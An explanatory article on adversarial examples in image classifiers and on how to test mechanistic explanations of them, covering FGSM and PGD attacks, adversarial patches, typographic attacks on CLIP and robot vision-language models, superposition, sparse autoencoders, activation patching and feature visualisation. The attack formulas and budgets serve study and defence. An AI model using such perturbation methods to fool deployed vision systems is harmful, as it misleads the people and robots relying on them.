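# Validating mechanistic explanations of adversarial vulnerability in vision models

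## What is an adversarial failure, and how can one look inside it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, networks that assign each image a class from a fixed list. A program can shift the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small to see, and the classifier then puts it in an unrelated class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described and named the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled them ostriches.

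In the same work, random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters more than its size. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, so the effect is not just an accident of one training run.

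### The definition and the budget

Write $x$ for an image, treated as a list of pixel values, $f(x)$ for the class the network assigns to it, and $\delta$ for the change, or perturbation. In the definition that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use, $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

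In a targeted attack the second condition becomes stricter: $f(x')$ must equal a class that the attacker chose beforehand. In both cases a person would still give the image its old label. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make, and it means nothing until one says how to measure the change. Two measures, or norms, dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

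An L2 budget limits the overall size of a change, however the attacker distributes it across the image. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change every pixel value at once, but each only up to a fixed limit. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1 allows the attacker to change a single value from 0 to 1, or to shift every value by 0.0026, which is less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 0.03 in every value, which has an L2 length of about 12.

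The budget also has to be small enough that the altered image keeps its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn the whole image grey. No classifier could correctly label such an image, so we would learn nothing from its error.

### From one gradient step to many

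A classifier computes a score, or logit, for every class and picks the class with the highest. The logit margin is the correct class's score minus the score of the class the attack targets, so a negative margin means the target class scores higher. An attack searches within the budget for a perturbation that makes the margin negative. Most attacks do this by raising the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to lower.

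Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a fast search for adversarial perturbations from the case of a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\delta$ adds $w^\top\delta$ to that score. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score most. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the increase is $\varepsilon m n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and $n = 150{,}528$, the score rises by about 10.5, though no single input changes noticeably.

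In a deep network the gradient of the loss takes the place of $w$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) runs the image through the network, computes the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$, and works backwards to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. It then discards the sizes, keeps the signs, and moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

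$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

One such move with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the smallest step in an 8-bit image after conversion, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, such moves made a smaller network misclassify 87% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

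One large step can miss, because the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a shorter step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. After each step it projects the image back into the permitted region, which for an L-infinity budget means clipping each value:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

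On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ and seven steps of size 2 during training. A pixel value that starts at 100 can rise to 108. If another step takes it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. To check that PGD was not stopping at poor solutions, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it does not rule out a rare perturbation that does far more damage.

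They used the same procedure as a defence. Adversarial training attacks the training images as training goes on and teaches the network their correct labels. Formally, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the worst permitted loss low:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A network trained against large FGSM perturbations learned to resist FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. Any claim about why a network is robust or fragile therefore has to specify the attack.

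### Patches and written words

Some attacks are plainly visible. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes printed stickers that work in almost any scene, and reports that one laid on a table made a classifier label the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. The attacker can change the pixels in a small area by any amount but leaves the rest of the image alone, so a budget on how much each pixel can change does not describe this attack.

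Written words can also fool a model, without any optimisation. CLIP is a model that matches images to text, and a handwritten label stuck on an object can make it classify the object by the word. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests such typographic attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which added text lowered accuracy by 26% on average. A person would still recognise the object, so the error counts as adversarial. But the text is a legible part of the image, and CLIP learned from images paired with text, whereas invisible noise has no such obvious content. There is little reason to assume that one explanation will cover both.

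### What the layers contain

Each layer between a network's input pixels and its output label produces a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, called its activations. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel that applies one filter across the whole image. A natural way to study a unit is to find the images that activate it most.

Feature visualisation uses an optimiser to construct an image, adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit, or a chosen direction in the space of activations, responds strongly. Szegedy and colleagues used the simpler method of searching existing images for the strongest responses. The digits that most activated one unit shared a visible trait, such as a round lower stroke, but so did the digits that most activated a random direction. They concluded that the space of activations, rather than the individual units, carries the meaning. Their result also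 means that a coherent set of images is weak evidence that the network uses the corresponding unit or direction.

Researchers now mostly look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and they usually assume that each feature is a direction. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give a curve detector as an example. If so, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum, $h \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength. The assumption is useful, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list representations that do not fit it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They also say that a feature needs more than a recognisable theme, and that changing it should change the model's behaviour.

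Directions need not be at right angles, and this has consequences that are easiest to see in a plane. Let a layer have two units, and let feature A have the direction $(1, 0)$ and feature B the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1. To read off a feature, the next layer takes the inner product of $h$ with its direction. Suppose B is active at strength 0.5 and A is absent. Then $h = (0.3, 0.4)$, and the readout of A is 0.3 when it ought to be 0. That 0.3 is interference: B's strength, 0.5, times the inner product of the two directions, 0.6. For any number of unit-length directions,

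$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i),$$

where the sum is the interference.

With only A and B, the network could have avoided this interference by choosing perpendicular directions. If we add a feature C with direction $(0.6, -0.8)$, some interference is unavoidable, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. The network can still cope if it ignores any readout below, say, 0.4, because B alone at strength 0.5 then does no harm. But if B and C are both active at 0.5, their sum is $h = (0.6, 0)$, the same vector that A alone would produce at strength 0.6, so no later layer can tell the two cases apart. An attacker who could switch on B and C together would therefore make the network register A, which is the basic idea behind the claim that superposition makes networks vulnerable.

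In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why training would lead to such an arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. It is less clear how far this carries over to large networks, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that nobody can measure superposition directly in a real model, since that would require knowing the model's true features.

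### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those features from the activations. It is a small second network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

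$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, where the error itself, $h - \hat h$, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The second term charges for the total strength of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero.

The goal is to have few latents active on an input, but this number, called L0, gives no useful gradient to train on. Some versions therefore drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents. A low L0 makes the description short and a low reconstruction error makes it complete, but lowering one tends to raise the other.

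Neither number measures whether the description is correct. Suppose an SAE has three latents that match A, B and C perfectly, and its input is the vector $(0.6, 0)$. It can reconstruct the vector exactly with A at 0.6, for an L0 of 1, or with B and C at 0.5 each, for an L0 of 2. The sparsity penalty favours A. If the image contained B and C, the SAE's description is wrong, even though it is sparse and reconstructs the vector exactly. Better training would not help, because the vector is the same whether the image contains A alone or B and C together.

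### General and particular accounts

A general account of adversarial failures explains why a network is vulnerable at all, while a particular account explains why one image, or one kind of attack, succeeds on one network. Gorton and Lewis present superposition as a general account. For typographic attacks on CLIP, *Not What You Asked For* cites work that traces the failure to certain attention heads in the later layers. Attention heads move information between parts of the image, and these heads carry information about written text into the summary that CLIP compares with candidate labels. *Dyslexify* (2025) then suppresses the components responsible. Researchers can test a particular account by ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or by activation patching, which swaps in values from another run.

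Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, in which many tiny changes add up. This is exactly right for a truly linear model, and FGSM raised the error of their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They counted the success of the same fast attack on deep networks as further evidence. But evidence for this general account need not show that a particular FGSM image fooled a network because the network responded linearly along the path from the original image to the altered one.

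*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from the original image to the altered one. ReLU networks are made of many linear pieces, and the paper's method finds exactly where a line crosses from one piece to the next. The two images lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That conclusion may be too strong, because a line can cross many pieces with nearly the same slope. Even so, FGSM's success on an image can't show whether the assumption holds for that image, because the attack only needs the signs of the gradient to give a harmful direction, however the network behaves along the path.

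Suppose an attack causes a classifier to label a photograph of a dog as an ostrich. A visualisation of the unit whose activation changed most might look like feathers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might show that a handful of latents became more active, and someone who favours superposition as an explanation could attribute the increase to interference. These accounts can all sound convincing and still be false, so they need to be tested.

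## What must a correct explanation of an adversarial failure show?

Suppose someone claims that five latents of a sparse autoencoder, all of which respond to feathery texture, made the network label the dog an ostrich. This means both that the latents represent feathers and that they caused the error. To test whether they caused it, a researcher has to change the latents, see how the network's answer changes, and show that other changes would not have had the same effect.

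*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) says explanations of networks should describe causal mechanisms inside the model and be falsifiable. For adversarial failures, one can break these criteria down into eight requirements.

| Requirement | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| State the behaviour and the inputs the claim covers | Adjusting the claim to whichever images came out well |
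| Faithfulness: match the network on attacked images as well as clean ones | Relying on a description that holds only where the network works |
| Necessity: restoring the clean values of the named parts restores the answer | Blaming parts that changed during the attack but did no harm |
| Sufficiency: inserting their attacked values into a clean run causes the error | Mistaking a fragment of the cause for the whole |
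| Specificity: matched random changes do much less | Crediting these parts with an effect that any similar change would have |
| Make predictions in advance | Telling a story that could fit any result |
| Discriminate between rivals | Counting evidence that fits every candidate as support for one |
| Stability across seeds and dictionaries | Mistaking an accident of one analysis for a fact about the network |

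### Stating the claim

"Feather latents cause the error" is too vague to test. A testable version names the network, the set of dog photographs, the attack (say, 20 steps of PGD towards "ostrich" with an L-infinity budget of 8/255) and the quantity to explain, usually the logit margin. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching results hold only for the inputs tested. The researcher should also fix the set of photographs before looking at the results, to avoid selectively reporting favourable examples, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's common faults.

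Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, needs to be measured separately on attacked images. Attacked images are so rare among natural ones that a simplified description of the network could agree with it on 99% of natural images and still be wrong about every attacked one. An average over all the images would hide this error if natural images greatly outnumbered attacked ones.

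### Patching and ablation

Activation patching tests the causal part of the claim. To test necessity, a researcher:

1. runs the network on the clean image and saves the activations of the named parts;
2. runs it on the attacked image and records the margin;
3. runs the attacked image again, but overwrites the named parts with their saved clean values when the computation reaches them;
4. lets the later layers continue from there and records the new margin.

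To test whether the attacked values are sufficient for the error, the researcher saves them and inserts them into a run on the clean image. The reverse experiment inserts clean values into a run on the attacked image. Heimersheim and Nanda, who write about language models, call this "denoising" and say it shows which values are sufficient to restore the correct behaviour. Here the behaviour to explain is the error, so denoising shows whether the attacked values were necessary for it.

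Ablation replaces a component's value with something uninformative, so it doesn't need a second version of the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages, random values and values resampled from other inputs as options. Ablation is a less specific test than patching, because if ablating a channel changes the model's answer, the channel may have carried either the attack or ordinary information about dogs. Patching between the clean and attacked versions of one photograph isolates the effect of the perturbation, since the two images are otherwise identical.

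The recovery fraction expresses how much of the damage a patch undoes:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched margin} - \text{attacked margin}}{\text{clean margin} - \text{attacked margin}}.$$

In an invented example, the dog photograph has a margin of +6 when clean and −4 when attacked. Restoring the clean values of the five feather latents raises the margin to +3, which undoes 70% of the damage ($R = (3+4)/(6+4) = 0.7$). As a control, the researcher restores five latents chosen at random, which raises the margin only to −3 and undoes 10% of the damage ($R = 0.1$).

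The fraction and the label can give different impressions. In this example the margin crosses zero at $R = 0.4$, so a patch with an $R$ of 0.3 undoes nearly a third of the damage without correcting the label. If the attack had barely succeeded, with a margin of −0.5, an $R$ of 0.08 would be enough to make the margin positive, and the change in label would exaggerate a tiny effect. A positive margin also doesn't guarantee the right label, because a third class may score higher than both. Barez and colleagues add that such fractions can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that they become unreliable when the clean and attacked scores are close, because the denominator is then near zero. Researchers should report the raw margins next to $R$.

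A large $R$ can also be trivial. If every path to the output runs through a layer, restoring that whole layer gives an $R$ of exactly 1, because the rest of the network then receives the same input as it did on the clean image. The 0.7 is interesting because it came from only five latents out of perhaps thousands, whereas restoring a whole layer doesn't help locate the failure. When the named parts are latents, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can itself move the margin, so the experiment also needs a control for that effect.

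### How much would a random change do?

One random control is too few, and a poorly chosen one can make the explanation look better than it is. Five random latents may be inactive on both images, so restoring them would change nothing. A fairer comparison matches the size of the change as well as the number of latents, and also adds a random noise vector of equal length to the same layer. Barez and colleagues recommend random components of matched size for both the necessity and the sufficiency test. They also measure a different kind of specificity by comparing a component's effect on the behaviour of interest with its effect on other behaviours. If ablating the feather latents harms car recognition as much as it weakens the attack, those latents probably do something more general than represent feathers.

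*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to predict social emotions. The paper's remedy for similar false alarms in AI is to repeat the analysis on $B$ randomised versions of the network and count how often they do at least as well as the real one:

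$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random results} \geq \text{real result}\}}{B+1}.$$

The same count works for random sets of latents. If none of 20 matched sets reaches an $R$ of 0.7, then $\hat p = 1/21$, or about 0.048.

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model, and did better than random guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish their accuracy at any layer from that of classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Similarly, if an analysis finds "feather" latents in both a trained image classifier and an untrained one, those latents are weak evidence about what training produced.

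### How patching can mislead

Suppose an attack changes two parts of a network, A and B, and either change alone is enough to cause the error. Restoring only one part doesn't correct the error, because the change to the other still causes it. Both parts get an $R$ of 0, so a researcher who runs only the necessity test will wrongly rule out both. If the error instead requires both changes, restoring either part gives an $R$ of 1, as though that part were responsible for the whole failure, but inserting either change alone into a clean run doesn't cause the error. Heimersheim and Nanda use this contrast between OR and AND arrangements to argue that the two directions of patching give different information.

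Networks can also compensate during the experiment. In language models, when a researcher disables an attention head, some other heads take over its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the experiment showed only about 30% of it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) deals with redundancy by testing every subset of a reported group of neurons. Five latents give 31 combinations, few enough to test easily.

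A patch can also mislead by producing a combination of values that no image would produce. In another invented case, the margin contains the term $-5(u-v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are units that always rise and fall together. Both are 1 on the clean image and 3 on the attacked one, so the term is zero each time and other terms cause the margin's fall from +6 to −4. Inserting only the attacked $u$ into the clean run changes the term to $-5(3-1) = -10$, and the margin drops to −4. Restoring only the clean $u$ in the attacked run changes the term to +10, so the margin returns to +6 and $R$ is 1. The unit $u$ therefore passes both tests, although $u$ and $v$ together contributed nothing to the failure. Patching both units together shows this, because it leaves the margin unchanged.

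Ablation carries a similar risk, and Heimersheim and Nanda think it tends to push a network further from its normal states than patching between two inputs does. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues argued that patching a chosen subspace of activations can activate pathways that are dormant on real inputs, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), who recount the exchange in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to find out why a particular attack worked, Wu and colleagues' reply isn't enough, because the unit $u$ gives excellent control over the margin but had no part in the failure.

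### Predictions, rivals and repetition

A researcher who has already seen which latents changed can nearly always find a story that connects them to the error. *Position* (2026), a paper on mechanistic claims in science, therefore calls for a "mechanism card" with each such claim. The card lists the assumptions, the aspects of the mechanism they determine, and at least one result that would rule the mechanism out. For the feather latents, a researcher could predict, before running new attacks, that successful attacks will raise these latents more than unsuccessful attacks of the same size. If they do not, that is evidence against the explanation.

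The same paper calls for tests in which competing mechanisms predict different results. In the two-unit layer described earlier, features B and C, active together at 0.5, produce exactly the vector that feature A produces at 0.6. An attack might have switched on B and C, whose interference made the network register A, or it might have switched on A directly. Restoring this layer's clean activations would remove the error in both cases, so a high $R$ does not distinguish them. Removing B from an earlier layer would, if that layer represents B separately. The readout of A would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 if interference was responsible, and stay at 0.6 if A was on. General accounts such as superposition need tests like this one because a single successful patch is compatible with many of them.

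The result should also hold when the analysis is repeated with different choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed, the SAE's dictionary, the value used for ablation and the sample of images. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits, the sub-networks that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, and reports that the evidence did not hold up. It also cites Miller and colleagues, who found that ablation-based scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method. An unstable result need not be worthless. Suppose a second SAE splits the five latents into eight, but restoring those eight moves the activation in much the same direction and gives a similar $R$. This undermines the claim that the network has five feather features, but not the claim about the direction.

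### Formal standards

Several groups have tried to define when a simple description counts as a correct account of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops one such framework as a foundation for the field. In this framework, an explanation consists of an algorithm with named intermediate variables and a map from the network's activations to those variables. The explanation is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

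An interchange intervention tests this with pairs of inputs. Suppose the hypothesis about a typographic attack is that the model computes two variables, the object and the written word, and outputs the word whenever there is one. One input is a photograph of a plain cup, and the other is a photograph of a lamp labelled "pen". Copying only the word variable from the lamp's run into the cup's run should make the hypothesized algorithm output "pen". The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, copying the activations that supposedly hold the word. If the network outputs "pen", it matches the algorithm. If it outputs "lamp", those activations also carry the object. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such trials on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

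*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that causal abstraction guarantees little if the map between the network and the algorithm may be arbitrarily complicated. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, if the activations still distinguish every input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's answer by itself and write back activations that produce it. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence, even though such models can't do the task.

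Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. But that assumes features are directions, so a correct explanation could fail the test if the network stores the relevant information in some other form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They did find that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests comparing the trained network with a random one. A high score is much better evidence if the trained network needs only a simple map and a random network needs a complicated one.

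Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by varying what it treats as irrelevant. If a channel matters only because it indicates whether feathers are present, then replacing its activation with one from any other image that also has feathers, or also lacks them, should not change the model's behaviour. If the margin changes a lot, the channel carried information that the hypothesis left out.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that both approaches tend to compare outputs and omit a direct check on the intermediate steps. They divide a network $t$ and a human-readable program $h$ into the same number of stages. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after stage $i$ into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Writing $t_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ stages and $t_{>i}$ for the rest,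 two of their four axioms require, for inputs $x$ from a stated distribution,

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

$$\Pr\big[t(x) = t_{>i}\big(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x)))\big)\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an error rate, not the perturbation budget. The upper condition requires the program's intermediate state to match the network's. The lower one requires the network's output to stay the same when the program computes the first $i$ stages. The other two axioms apply the same checks to one stage at a time, which is easier to pass because errors from earlier stages can't accumulate.

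They applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and compared two accounts of 34 neurons in its second block. Replacing the corresponding computation with the simpler account changed the output in about 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the more complicated account. But the simpler account got the neurons' states wrong in 31% of cases, compared with 18% for the other. Testing outputs alone would therefore have favoured the account that describes the neurons' states less accurately.

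The axioms leave the researcher to choose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. In the same case study, $\gamma$ sets active neurons to an amplified value, and without that amplification the 1.3% rises to 25%. The program's states must also be discrete, so $\alpha$ has to round. An attack can work through many small shifts in activation, and if $\alpha$ rounds them away, it maps the attacked state and the clean one to the same program state.

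### Several explanations can pass

Even when an explanation passes its tests, other explanations may pass them equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions and enumerated every explanation they could. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed exclusive-or. Of its possible sub-networks, 85 reproduced the function perfectly when run alone. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. When the researchers instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matches, they found 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm.

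Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once lowered the count, perhaps because fewer neurons were idle. In a larger classifier for handwritten 0s and 1s, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy networks, and many of the circuits must overlap heavily, so the totals are weak evidence of how many distinct explanations a large vision model would allow. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also finds that, in pre-trained language models from three families, more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for the same behaviour.

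*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of two competing explanations that pass the same kind of test. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output stays correct when B is set to zero, which supports "A does it", and when A is set to zero, which supports "B does it". The two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them, but further interventions can rule both out. If A is forced to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the B-only explanation predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, so only the explanation that names both nodes survives.

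Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation need not be unique for someone who wants only prediction and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, and points out that anyone who believes in one true mechanism needs evidence that singles it out. More demanding questions help, because as long as some explanation answers them all perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do. Attacked images are such questions, since two circuits that agree on every clean digit may disagree on the attacked versions.

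If mechanisms A and B can each carry an attack to the output, an explanation that includes only A may still pass a sufficiency test. It may then lead to a repair of A alone, and an attacker could still attack the model through B.

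## Can feature visualisation explain attacked images?

The feather explanation of the mislabelled dog requires someone to decide that certain units or latents represent feathers. People often decide this using feature visualisation, by looking at the optimised image and naming what it shows. But the image depends on how researchers restrict the optimiser as well as on the network, and much the same optimisation produces adversarial examples.

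### How the optimiser builds an image

Write $a_u(x)$ for the activation of unit $u$ on image $x$. Activation maximisation, the algorithm behind feature visualisation, keeps the trained network fixed and looks for the image with the highest activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, a_u(x).$$

There is usually no way to find the true maximum, so the search follows the gradient uphill to a local one, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out. It typically starts from random noise and repeats the step

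$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a_u(x).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and the researcher chooses the number of steps. The target can be a single neuron, a whole channel, a class logit, or any direction in activation space, such as that of an SAE latent. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better images from optimising logits than from optimising class probabilities, possibly because the easiest way to make "ostrich" more probable is often to lower the logits of the other classes, which adds nothing that looks like an ostrich.

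Without further restrictions, the optimiser usually produces an illegible image full of noise and fine repeating patterns. The unit responds strongly to them, although nothing like them occurs in photographs. Olah and colleagues attribute part of the problem to layers that skip or pool neighbouring positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also think these images are closely related to adversarial examples.

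Researchers restrict the search to produce images that people can interpret. A frequency penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, but it also suppresses genuine edges. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after small distortions. A learned prior is the strongest restriction because it limits the optimiser to images that a generative model trained on real photographs can produce.

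Learned priors give the most realistic images, but they make it hard to tell which parts of an image come from the network under study. Suppose a unit responds only to feathery texture, and the generative model was trained on images where only birds have feathers. The visualisation will show a bird, and a researcher may conclude that the unit detects birds. Weaker restrictions add less, but they still shape the image. For most of their images, Olah and colleagues took 2,560 optimisation steps, and at each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%. They also optimised spatial frequencies instead of pixels, scaled to reduce fine patterns.

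A single image may also show only part of what activates a unit. One of their GoogLeNet visualisations had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it fitted this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no simple name would fit it.

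### The same search as an attack

An attack that aims to turn the dog into an ostrich solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; z_{\text{ostrich}}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{dog}}(x+\delta),$$

where $z$ is a class's logit. A visualisation of the ostrich class solves

$$\max_{x}\; z_{\text{ostrich}}(x)-\lambda R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this counts. Both searches follow the gradient of the ostrich logit back through the same network. The attack starts from a photograph and has a budget, while the visualisation starts from noise and has a regulariser, the term $R$. If we start the visualisation from the dog photograph and replace the regulariser with a budget, we have a targeted attack that merely ignores the dog's score.

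The regulariser matters because it suppresses patterns that attacks can exploit. Suppose a unit's response is $3s + 4h$, where $s$ is the strength of a feather pattern and $h$ is the strength of a fine checkerboard orthogonal to it. If the regulariser rules out the checkerboard, an image of length 1 contains only feathers and produces a response of 3. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 would choose $s = 0.6$ and $h = 0.8$, for a response of 5. The visualisation correctly shows that feathers activate the unit, but it omits the checkerboard, which contributes 3.2 of the 5 in the attack.

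The choice of norm can widen this gap. Olah and colleagues compared the directions of steepest change under several measures of distance, including their own, which scales frequencies. The direction contains more fine patterns than the ordinary gradient under the L-infinity norm, which FGSM and PGD commonly use, and fewer under the frequency-scaled measure. So a visualisation and an attack can target the same unit and still produce very different patterns.

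### Networks trained to resist attacks

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, maximised single components of a network's internal representation without regularisation or post-processing. Standard networks often gave unsatisfying images, while adversarially trained ones gave high-level features that a person could easily recognise. Regularisation improved the standard networks' images only somewhat, and Engstrom and colleagues warn that it may hide features the network uses.

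The training objective roughly explains the difference. For a small L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, an attack can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the budget times the summed magnitudes of the gradient's entries. Adversarial training lowers the loss under attack, so it penalises sensitivity to thousands of pixels at once unless that sensitivity also helps classification. Many fine patterns then disappear from the gradient, so the visualisation optimiser no longer finds them.

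This doesn't yet explain why the remaining gradient looks meaningful to people, a property researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation based on the idea that natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. If a classifier barely responds to changes that lead off this manifold, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold, so following the gradient produces other plausible images. In support, the paper notes that the gradients of robust classifiers resemble the scores of diffusion models, which are image generators. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable.

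Such gradients can also arise without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Even adversarial training that takes little compute seems to be enough. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), networks trained against a single PGD step gave clear patterns that persisted across random initialisations and were only slightly less complex than those from seven-step training.

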